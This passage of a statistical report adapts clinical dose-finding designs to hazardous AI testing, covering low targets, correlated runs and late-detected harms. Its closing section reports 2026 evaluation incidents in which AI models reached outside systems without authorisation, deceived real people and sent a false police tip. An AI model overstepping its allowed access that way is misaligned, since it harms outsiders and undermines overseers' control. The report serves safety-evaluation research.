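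Drug trials have the same row, but it is less harmful there because the target is high. With a target of 30%, a dose at twice the target rate has only a 6% chance of causing no DLT in three patients. With a target of 0.001, a test level at twice the target rate has a 99.4% chance of three clean runs. Larger batches help, but even at ten times the target rate, 100 runs in a row will be clean 37% of the time. The stricter boundaries that Yuan and colleagues offer to cautious investigators do not help, because they lower λd but leave λe unchanged.

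BOIN's rule for dropping a dose fails in the opposite direction. Under its uniform prior, three clean runs (runs without a harm event) still leave a 99.6% chance (0.999⁴) that the rate exceeds 0.001, which is above the 95% limit. Applied literally, the rule would close the level after those three runs, even though the same result meets the condition for escalating. The two rules would conflict until the 51st clean run. This conflict appears at any target below about 1.3%, so a developer with a low target can't use either rule at its default settings.

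### How many clean runs would be enough

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all clean | 95% upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. Nine clean patients would therefore put the upper limit below a 30% target, and BOIN goes up after three, which is a third of that evidence. For a target of 0.001, testers need 2,995 clean runs, and three runs are about a thousandth of that. (Runs of one model tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be higher.)

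### Penalising a wrong step up

BOIN treats all mistakes as equally bad. Duan and colleagues express this as a table of losses, with 1 for every wrong decision and 0 for every right one. Equal losses are hard to defend for hazardous tests, because staying at a stage too long wastes computing time, while moving up too soon may injure somebody. The modification below assigns a larger loss to moving up too soon. It is original to this report, unpublished elsewhere, and has not yet been tested in simulations.

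Suppose that going up from a level that is exactly at the target costs c times as much as staying at a level that is too low. Testers should then go up only if the results are at least c times as likely under φ1 as under φ:

φ1^m × (1 − φ1)^(n − m) ≥ c × φ^m × (1 − φ)^(n − m)

Taking logarithms and rearranging, as in the original derivation, gives

λe = {log[(1 − φ1) / (1 − φ)] − (log c) / n} / log[φ(1 − φ1) / (φ1(1 − φ))]

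The only new part is (log c)/n, subtracted from the numerator. When n is small, this term makes λe negative, and then no result permits a step up, not even zero events. As n grows, the term shrinks and λe returns to its usual value. The first possible step up comes when

n ≥ log c / log[(1 − φ1) / (1 − φ)]

The table gives the number of clean runs or patients this requires.

| Target rate φ | c = 2 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
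|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 5% | 34 | 111 | 222 |
| 1% | 172 | 572 | 1,143 |
| 0.1% | 1,732 | 5,752 | 11,504 |

With c = 10 and a target of 0.001, going up a level requires 5,752 runs if there are no harm events and 7,029 if there is one. The derivation leaves out the even worse mistake of going up from a level where the harm rate is φ2. Weighting that mistake by c as well raises 5,752 to about 5,950 and leaves the requirement of 15 patients at a 30% target unchanged, so omitting it makes little difference.

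The penalty has the same effect as a prior that makes φ c times as probable as φ1. Unequal priors can make BOIN's boundaries cross, but the penalty only lowers λe, so it can't cause this. A design with the penalty falls outside the version of BOIN the FDA recognised, which requires equal priors.

Setting c to about 3.3 requires the same 2,995 clean runs as the 95% upper limit. Drug trials offer one precedent for a larger value. Tighiouart and Rogatko use a design called escalation with overdose control, in which investigators choose the next dose so that its probability of exceeding the MTD equals a preset bound. In their trial of DZ-002, a drug for advanced cancers, the bound starts at 10% and rises in steps to at most 50%, so caution is greatest at the start, as with (log c)/n. A bound of 10% suits someone who considers each milligram above the MTD nine times as bad as each milligram below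 it.

The repair requires many observations. Fifteen patients without toxicity are half of a typical 30-patient trial, so no oncologist would set c at 10 just to move up from the lowest dose. AI testers can run short tests thousands of times, but at the 100 million tokens per attempt that the UK AI Security Institute allowed Mythos Preview, 5,752 runs at a single level would use 575 billion tokens. For long tests, a developer would have to accept a higher φ and rely on containment to keep harm events from reaching anyone.

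### Who could justify the number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer may accept. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set these limits, although companies already set them implicitly with every release. Giving regulators this role seems right for harm to outsiders, since a developer gains from faster testing but does not suffer all the harm from an accident.

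Regulators in other industries have chosen limits in three ways. Some look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. A few, notably in shipping, weigh costs against benefits. Most appear to copy other industries or countries, which may be why so many use the same limit of one in a million per year for an individual's death. Limits for large accidents vary much more, so a developer could find precedents for very different target rates. Koessler and colleagues report that, for an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly chance of one in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels allows one in 100 billion.

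AI companies have so far specified severities of harm without probabilities. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, none of twelve companies' policies expresses the accepted risk as severity times probability, and none documents how the company arrived at it. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the study assessed. xAI's policy refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, which makes it harder to tie their safety measures to specific harms. It lists acceptance criteria tied to harm as an open problem and mentions proposals to let panels of affected groups help set them.

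Even an agreed limit on harm would not be a target rate yet. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a developer's tests kill somebody outside the company. The developer makes 10,000 hazardous runs a year, and believes that one harm event in 100,000 would lead to a death. Then

φ = 0.0001 / (10,000 × 0.00001) = 0.001

This is one way to arrive at the target used above. Its weak point is the figure of one in 100,000, which nobody can measure. The result also depends heavily on the limit chosen. The UK's nuclear regulator calls a yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000, but "broadly acceptable" only below 1 in a million. With the lower figure, φ becomes 0.00001, and testers would need about 300,000 clean runs, or thirty years at 10,000 runs a year, to show that they had met it. When a target is too low to verify with test runs,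 the case for safety has to rest on containment.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are unreliable and companies have an incentive to make them low. An interval rule gives φ a bigger role than they recommend for risk estimates. But testers count harm events directly rather than estimating them, so the doubtful step is choosing φ, not comparing the results with it. Developers should fix c in advance along with φ, because choosing c means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger, a question Koessler and colleagues ask of anyone setting a limit.

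### Events of different severity

A single rate also doesn't reflect how bad each event is. As *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* explains, oncologists grade side effects from 0 to 5, but most designs record only whether the patient had a DLT, generally meaning grade 3 or higher. A death then counts the same as a treatable grade 3 event. Severity varies even more in AI tests, where a model that scans a forbidden port and one that shuts down a hospital's network would each add one harm event to the count.

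Some designs use the grades of side effects to set the next dose. In the DZ-002 trial, the first patient receives 0.8 mg per kilogram. If the worst side effect is grade 0 or 1, the next patient gets 1.6 mg, but after a grade 2 event the next patient gets only 1.2 mg. Tighiouart and Rogatko simulated 2,000 trials for each of several scenarios. When the MTD was high, 23% of patients received an overdose if grade 2 events were fairly rare at the lowest dose, and 17% if they were common. The drawback is that the extra caution slows escalation. In two scenarios with a low MTD, the trial recommended a suitable dose 74% of the time when grade 2 events were rarer and 65% when they were common.

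This only partly answers the objection. The design distinguishes mild events from moderate ones, but the worry about AI tests is severe events, and there it still groups grades 3 and 4 together as DLTs and has no separate category for deaths. For the most severe events, the count-based rules used in vaccine trials are a better template, because one such event stops testing until a review, whatever the rate. Regulators in other industries do something similar when they set lower limits on the likelihood of accidents that kill more people.

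The milder grades are still useful to AI testers, because minor events are frequent enough to measure. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for this reason. A near miss might be a run in which the model tries a blocked connection and then gives up. Testers need only 299 clean runs to put an upper limit of 1% on the rate of such events, and 59 for a limit of 5%. But a low rate of near misses is reassuring only if severe events usually develop from minor ones, because a model that behaved well in almost every run and then did something drastic would pass the test.

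## Repeated runs of one model are not independent patients

The last section's figure of 2,995 clean runs holds only if the runs are independent. Interval designs assume that patients are independent, which is usually reasonable because they are different people. AI testers run one model many times, often on the same few tasks, and runs of the same task tend to end the same way. A batch of these runs can therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

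### What the binomial formula requires

If every run has an event with probability p, the chance of m events in n runs is

P(m events) = n! / [m! × (n − m)!] × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m)

BOIN's boundaries come from comparing this chance under different values of p. The formula requires the same p for every run, outcomes that do not affect each other, and a number of runs that does not depend on the results.

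The formula still holds when patients differ in how sensitive they are to a drug. Suppose half of all patients would always have a DLT at some dose and the other half never would. Three patients picked at random would still behave like three coin tosses, because each is a new draw from the population. If doctors instead gave the drug to one patient three times, they would see either three DLTs or none. Differences between tasks are a much bigger problem in AI testing than differences between patients are in a drug trial, because testers reuse tasks, while a trial counts each patient only once.

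### Where the dependence comes from

Every run uses the same weights, so a test with 300 runs still has only one subject. This matters little if testers only want to know how that model performs on a given task, because a model's words are sampled partly at random in each run. Bay and Yearick (*When More Sampling Hurts*, 2026) checked this on a published log in which a small Llama model answered 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and the resulting correlation between runs was about 0.0007. This is good evidence that runs are close to independent for short text answers, but agents that share a live environment could still affect each other.

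Testers lose this independence if they turn off the randomness. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, ran each of 225 short scenarios 30 times on each model, at a setting where the answers barely vary. Treating each model's 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small (roughly the square root of 30).

Task difficulty is a larger source of dependence, because a model that has broken into or failed to break into a practice server will probably get the same result on that server again. Results on different tasks can also be dependent if the tasks resemble each other. If ten cyber tasks all depend on the same trick for escaping a container, a model that can use the trick may pass all ten.

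Human testers can create dependence too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply. The expert has run one trial, not a hundred. An independent repeat would use a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first trial.

Finally, the runs may share an environment and a grader. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow connections, request limits, retry rules and loose scoring as sources of variation between runs. But a fault that lasts for the whole batch, such as a misconfigured environment, can push every run in the same direction, so that they agree on a wrong answer.

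### The rate on these tasks and the rate on tasks like them

Suppose testers write 30 tasks and run each ten times. They could use the results to estimate how often the model succeeds on those 30 tasks, or how often it succeeds on tasks of that kind, treating the 30 as a sample. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

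Repeated runs improve the estimate of how the model does on the 30 tasks, but they soon stop improving the estimate for the wider kind of task. After a thousand runs of each task, testers would know almost exactly how the model does on all 30, but they still wouldn't know whether they had picked unusually easy ones.

An interval rule nearly always needs the wider rate, because an attacker will not keep to the testers' list and the next harm event may come in a situation nobody wrote a task for. The narrower rate is enough only when the listed tasks are themselves the concern, as when a policy names a single protocol.

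### What clustered runs are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes are within a group, which here is all the runs of one task. It ranges from 0 for independent outcomes to 1 for identical ones. If the overall event rate is p and one run of a task has had an event, the probability that another run of that task has one is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, this probability is 58%, compared with 40% if the runs were independent.

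Statisticians use ρ to work out how much a clustered sample is worth. A single run has variance p(1 − p), and two runs of the same task have covariance ρp(1 − p). With m runs of a task there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of events on that task has variance

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect. It is 1 if the runs are independent and rises with both ρ and the number of runs per task. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would provide the same information.

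For 30 tasks with ten runs each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 runs are worth 300 / 3.7, or about 81. Other ways of dividing 300 runs give very different values:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.7 | 81 |
| 10 | 30 | 9.7 | 31 |
| 1 | 300 | 90.7 | 3.3 |

More runs of the same 30 tasks would add little. Bay and Yearick point out that the runs of one task can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent runs. With ρ = 0.3, 30 tasks are worth at most 100 independent runs, and 3,000 runs are already worth 98.

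The effective sample size applies only to the success rate across all tasks of this kind. If the model succeeds in half of the 300 runs, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of 5.7 percentage points. The correct margin is 10.9 points for that wider rate and 4.7 points for the rate on the 30 tasks themselves. The second margin is slightly smaller than the usual formula gives because differences in difficulty add no uncertainty when the tasks are fixed.

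### How dependence changes a decision

The design effect describes the spread of the results but does not give the chance of a particular result, such as a clean cohort. Statisticians often calculate that chance with the beta-binomial model. In this model, each task's event rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and runs of the same task are independent given that rate. The average rate is α / (α + β), and ρ is 1 / (α + β + 1).

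Take an average rate of 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, which make α = 0.4 and β = 0.6. The chance that three runs of one task are all clean is

β(β + 1)(β + 2) / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)(α + β + 2)] = (0.6 × 1.6 × 2.6) / (1 × 2 × 3) = 0.416

If the runs were independent, it would be 0.6³ = 0.216. The table gives all four results, with BOIN's decisions for a 30% target.

| Events in three runs | Decision | Chance if independent | Chance if ρ = 0.5 |
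|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go up | 21.6% | 41.6% |
| 1 | Stay | 43.2% | 19.2% |
| 2 | Go down | 28.8% | 16.8% |
| 3 | Go down and drop the level | 6.4% | 22.4% |

Going up is the wrong decision here because a rate of 40% is above the target, and the correlation makes that mistake almost twice as likely. It also more than triples the chance of dropping the level for good. Correlated runs make the results more extreme in both directions, so testers cannot correct for them just by making the rule stricter. In this example, they could avoid the problem by using three unrelated tasks instead of running one task three times.

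Clean results are also easier to get at a low target. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.001 and ρ is 0.3, so that a task that has caused one harm event has about a 30% chance of causing another on the next run. With a new task for every run, 2,995 runs reduce the chance of a clean result to 5%. With ten runs per task, testers need 693 tasks and 6,930 runs to reach the same 5%. Repeating tasks may still be the better choice if writing a task costs much more than running it. But with only 30 tasks, a million runs of each would all be clean about 40% of the time, because the few tasks that bring out the harm are probably not among the 30.

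Multiplying 2,995 by the design effect would have given about 11,100 runs instead of 6,930. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a rough approximation and recommends the beta-binomial model. Under both methods, clustering makes a clean result more likely and therefore less reassuring.

### How strong the correlation is in practice

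Evaluation researchers have measured ρ, or something equivalent, on several kinds of test. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the ratio of adjusted to unadjusted error was 3.05, so the questions are worth only about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which puts the same 250 maths questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. With ten questions per group, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28, almost the same as in the worked example. Clustering does not always matter much, as the ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

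Tests of agents show similar values. *EVA-Bench* (2026) ran voice agents five times on each of 213 scenarios and found a ρ of 0.27 to 0.31 for task completion. Mustahsan and colleagues ran models up to 64 times per question on the benchmarks GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, which requires finding and combining documents. They found a ρ of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES.

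ρ is much higher when one template produces many questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average ρ across 30 models was 0.90, so its roughly 5,000 questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this increases the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate three leading models whose scores lie within one point of each other.

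| Test | What forms a group | ρ | Most that one group can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, MGSM | One question in ten languages | About 0.28 | 3.5 |
| EVA-Bench | Runs of one scenario | 0.27–0.31 | 3.2–3.7 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Runs of one question | 0.30–0.77 | 1.3–3.3 |
| Bay and Yearick, maths problems | Runs of one problem | 0.41–0.61 | 1.6–2.5 |
| DiagnosticIQ | Questions from one rule | 0.87–0.91 | 1.1 |

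None of these tests measured harm events, and ρ could be quite different for those. But the values are high enough that a tester who hasn't measured ρ should not assume it is zero.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as desirable, because it means that the agent behaves consistently and the differences in outcome come from the tasks. But it also means that repeating a task adds very little information for a tester who wants to estimate a rate. On the hardest GAIA questions, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o, which got 6.6% right, and 0.63 for GPT-5, which got 44.2% right. If stronger models are generally more consistent, repeated runs will give testers less information as models improve.

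Repeated ratings from one AI grader have the same weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each answer ten times. Those ten ratings held as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, depending on the model, and doubling the number of ratings added almost nothing.

Developers rarely publish enough to correct for any of this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but reported only how many prompts produced a harmful one. Readers can estimate that the rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%, but they cannot calculate the rate for individual responses, which are what users receive. None of nine such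 documents from AI developers described the dependence between responses.

### The bias that the rule creates

Even with perfectly independent patients, a dose-finding rule breaks one requirement of the binomial formula, because the results decide how many patients each dose gets. Flournoy and Oron (2018), in *Statistical Implications of Informative Dose Allocation in Binary Regression*, show what this does to the observed toxicity rate. Let F be the true rate at a dose, N the number of patients who end up receiving it, and T the number of them with a DLT. Then the average observed rate is

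E[T/N] = F − Cov(T/N, N) / E[N]

Cov(T/N, N) is the covariance between the observed rate and the number of patients. It is positive if high observed rates tend to occur with many patients, and negative if they tend to occur with few. The observed rate is right on average only if this covariance is zero, which it hardly ever is under a rule that reacts to the results.

At a dose above the target, investigators move down after a bad first cohort, so the high toxicity rate they observed is based on few patients. After a lucky first cohort they stay, and later patients bring the rate back up towards the true value. The covariance between the observed rate and the number of patients is therefore negative, which makes the dose look more toxic than it is. Below the target, investigators move up after a clean first cohort, so its low rate goes uncorrected and the dose looks safer than it is.

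In one example, testers do three runs at a test level with a true event rate of 40%. If two or three runs have an event, they leave that level permanently. Otherwise, they do three more. At another level, with a true rate of 20%, they leave permanently if none of the first three runs has an event, and otherwise do three more.

| Level | True rate | Average observed rate, independent runs | Average observed rate, ρ = 0.5 within each three |
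|---|---|---|---|
| Above the target | 40% | 45.8% | 49.0% |
| Below the target | 20% | 14.9% | 13.3% |

If the final total at the upper level is three runs, two or three of them must have produced events. This is why Flournoy and Oron reject the common belief that T is binomial once N is known. Correlated runs make the bias worse, as the last column shows, because they make extreme first cohorts more common.

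This problem has little effect on how BOIN chooses the next dose. The likelihood still contains the same powers of F and 1 − F as the binomial formula, so comparing two possible rates gives the same answer as before. The problem affects the final choice of dose more, because isotonic regression uses the observed rates directly. For AI testers, the concern is underestimated rates, because the milder levels, where a developer may decide to let the model work freely, will look safer than they are.

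Tests of ability are also biased if testers stop early because of poor results. *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* describes a two-stage cancer trial that treats 13 patients and continues to 34 only if at least four respond. If the true response rate is 30%, the observed rate averages 26.9%. A tester who abandons a hard task after a run of failures would underestimate a dangerous ability in the same way.

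### What the repairs can do

The most effective fix is to use more tasks and fewer runs of each. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to spend 400 runs when tasks vary five times as much as runs of the same task. A hundred tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. However, their basic formula for the standard error counts every run as independent, so it misses this benefit. New tasks also cost money, and hazardous ones need expert authors. They help only if they are really different, so a developer gains very little by generating 300 variants of one template.

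Testers can also leave the tasks unchanged and correct the standard error. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for how far results within each group depart from the average together. It works well with many groups but poorly with few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small datasets and found that with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, Miller's correction also fell short of 95% on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every size, but the simulation favoured it because the data were generated from that same Bayesian model.

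Standard errors have a worse problem when no run produces a harm event, which is the result testers hope for. The estimated error is then exactly zero, with or without Miller's correction, so three clean runs would seem to prove that the model is never harmful.

Correcting the standard error would not change BOIN's escalation decisions, because its default boundaries are the same whether 300 runs count as 300 independent runs or 81. The correction matters only in a rule that depends on the amount of evidence, such as the penalised rule in the last section, which requires the results to be at least c times as likely under φ1 as under φ.

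Take a target of 5%, c = 10, and 300 clean runs from 30 tasks:

| How testers treat the 300 clean runs | How many times likelier under φ1 than under φ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As independent | 518 | Go up |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | 14 | Go up |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.5 | 6 | Stay |
| As 81 independent runs | 5 | Stay |

The evidence is far weaker than it looks, and the decision depends on ρ. Testers can't estimate ρ from 300 clean runs, because they need at least some events to see whether events cluster. They would have to take the value from near misses, an earlier model or a cautious guess.

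Hierarchical models estimate the overall rate and the differences between groups together. They pull each group's estimate partly towards the others, more strongly where a group has few results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. A simple average over all the items would be about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning items. The hierarchical model put overall performance about halfway between the coding and reasoning scores, with a wide interval.

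Luettgau and colleagues also object to comparing a single score with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25%, a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one of 25.1%. The same objection applies to BOIN's boundaries, and a rule could meet it by using the probability that the true rate is above the limit. Their test for equal performance is less convincing, because they treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This can easily happen when the outer interval is wide for lack of data.

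*New Report* describes a similar method, which NIST tried on 22 models. It gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions. The report also shows why an average is not enough. Models scored about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies. On the table questions, they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions, so repeated runs add less information there.

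*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods, including one that resamples whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the resampling estimates. This stability is useful, but when there are few results, it comes partly from the statistical model's assumptions. Hierarchical models also pull the groups' estimates toward each other, which can hide the one task on which an AI model is unusually dangerous, so testers should also look at the raw results for each task.

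Testers who check after every few runs also get many chances to be misled by a lucky streak. Sequentially valid tests, such as AgentAssay's sequential probability ratio test, control the error rate however often testers look. The penalised rule has a similar guarantee. If the true rate is at or above φ, the likelihood ratio has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching c, by Ville's inequality. With c = 20, testers would wrongly go up from such a level at most 5% of the time. The guarantee requires the right likelihood, so testers with clustered runs need to calculate the ratio task by task. It also does not correct the bias in the observed rate.

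All of these methods need several independent groups, but some sources of dependence put every run in the same group. A thousand runs on a thousand different tasks still test only one model version, so they cannot show how the next version will behave. An unnoticed environment fault that affects every run is also hard to detect from the results. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dead network connection makes every harm event impossible. A batch of any size then has at least a 5% chance of showing no harm events, even if the model would otherwise do harm in every run. If the true harm rate with a working connection is 0.001, the chance of seeing no harm events in 2,995 runs is 9.75%, compared with 5% if the connection were certain to work.

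Testers can look for such a fault by running the same test on a model known to be capable of producing the event. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this a positive control. If that model's runs are clean too, the test is probably faulty.

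## Outcomes that are seen late or not at all

A dead network connection produces clean runs by making harm events impossible. Testers can also record a run as clean when a harm event happened but nobody has noticed it. BOIN cannot allow for this, because it assumes that investigators know every outcome before they choose the next dose. Oncologists have methods for outcomes that are observed late, but some outcomes in AI testing are never observed.

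### How trials handle late side effects

Every protocol sets an assessment window, the period after treatment starts in which a side effect can count as a DLT. Lin and Yuan (2018), in *Time-to-Event Model-Assisted Designs to Accelerate Phase I Clinical Trials*, explain that the window should be long enough to capture every DLT that matters for finding the MTD. The window is 28 days for many chemotherapies, but it can be three to six months or longer for targeted drugs and immunotherapies, whose side effects often come late. More than half of the severe side effects in 36 trials of targeted drugs came after the first treatment cycle.

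The simplest response is to pause the trial until the window closes for everyone at the current dose, but this is slow. Lin and Yuan describe a planned melanoma trial with 21 patients in cohorts of three, a three-month window and about two new patients a month. Recruiting everyone would take less than 11 months. Pausing for the full window after each of the first six cohorts could add 18 months, and patients with advanced cancer may not be able to wait.

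The rolling six design avoids some of the pauses. Investigators count the patients with a DLT, those without one and those whose outcome is pending, then use these counts to look up the next dose in a table. The design is as easy to use as 3+3 but less accurate than designs that fit a statistical model.

Time-to-event designs count a pending patient as a fraction of a patient. Let p be the DLT rate at the current dose, and let w be the chance that a DLT would have appeared by now in a patient who is going to have one. A pending patient either will never have a DLT, with probability 1 − p, or will have one later, with probability p(1 − w). The chance of seeing no DLT so far is therefore

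(1 − p) + p(1 − w) = 1 − wp

Lin and Yuan replace 1 − wp with (1 − p)^w, which is almost the same. For p = 0.3 and w = ⅓, the two values are 0.900 and 0.888. A patient who finishes the window without a DLT contributes 1 − p to the likelihood, so the replacement lets a pending patient count as a fraction w of a patient who has finished without one. The weight w is usually the share of the window that the patient has completed. A patient who has had a DLT counts in full straight away.

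Suppose the target is 30%, the window is 90 days, and six patients have received the current dose. One has had a DLT and two have finished the window without one. The other three have had no DLT after 10, 20 and 30 days, so together they count as 60/90, or 0.67 of a patient.

| How investigators treat the three pending patients | Observed rate | BOIN's decision |
|---|---|---|
| As if they had finished without a DLT | 1 of 6 = 16.7% | Go up |
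| As 0.67 of a patient | 1 of 3.67 = 27.3% | Stay |
| Leave them out | 1 of 3 = 33.3% | Stay |

If the three remain free of DLTs for another 17 days, they will count as 1.23 patients. The rate will then be 1 in 4.23, or 23.6%, and the investigators can raise the dose. They will have waited 17 days instead of the 80 the last patient needs to finish.

Pauses are still needed when patients are counted as fractions. Three patients who started treatment yesterday together count as 0.03 of a patient, but their observed DLT rate is zero, so the investigators could raise the dose under BOIN's boundary. The usual choice of w also assumes that a DLT is equally likely on any day of the window. If every DLT came in the third month, a patient at day 60 would count as two-thirds of a patient but provide no information. Lin and Yuan still found in simulations that this simple choice worked well, and they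 offer other weights for drugs whose side effects cluster in one part of the window.

### When testers found the harm events of 2026

A capability test usually gives its result as soon as the run ends, because a program can check whether the model completed the task. But a harm event may be recorded in one unread transcript among thousands. Several cases from 2026 show how long it can go unnoticed.

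| Disclosed | Kind of event | Count | When it happened | When people learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | Unauthorised access to another company's systems | One main incident | By mid-July | By mid-July |
| Anthropic, 30 July | Unauthorised access to three organisations' systems | 6 of 141,006 runs | From April | 23–24 July |
| UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | Unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations | 10 of 122 runs | 25–28 July | 28 July |
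| Anthropic, 9 September | Unauthorised access to outside systems | 1 more run | January | August at the earliest |
| Anthropic and police, 9 October | False tip to a police website | One case | 18 July | Police learned on 7 October |

The first row is the Hugging Face incident that CSIS describes. OpenAI (2026) reports that security staff at both companies noticed the activity. OpenAI did not publish the number of runs, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Its later review also found a few cases in which models had used accounts on other services.

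That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Staff found three incidents within a day of starting, but the earliest dated from April. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the gap of roughly three months and noted that the review began only two days after OpenAI's announcement. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

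The first search also overlooked transcripts of a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic reported in September. Staff had found the transcripts in August while gathering material for a planned independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed, and the company found no other case as serious as the four.

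The British case was discovered much faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, including attempts to deceive real people. The institute found no resulting harm. The actions began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not raise an alarm until the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. A tester who applied an interval rule on 27 July would have counted no harm events and moved up.

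Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and describes the impact as minimal. A case involving a false tip about an unsolved murder became public at the same time. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a model sent the tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, and Anthropic told the police 81 days later. The site had marked the tip as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

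Judgements about an event can also change after it is discovered, as sometimes happens with DLTs. In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that their behaviour was reckless. It had also praised its newest model for stopping once it recognised a real target, but when staff re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it mostly carried on. Such revisions don't change the count of harm events if testers define a harm event by what the model did, regardless of its reasons.

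### What a raw rate from these counts means

Dividing events by runs gives very different rates.

| Runs with a harm event | Runs or transcripts reviewed | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7, all four Anthropic incidents | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| 6, Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 1 in 23,501 |
| 10, UK institute, all models | 122 | 8.2% |
| 9, UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 20.9% |
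| 1, UK institute, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2.9% |
| 0, UK institute, the other five models | 44 | 0% |

The first two rows describe nearly the same events, but the rate differs about 3,000-fold because Anthropic widened the search. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which a break-in was never likely. Even the 141,006 runs are a poor denominator, since the incidents happened only where a configuration error had left internet access open. Dividing by the number of runs with that error would give a more useful rate.

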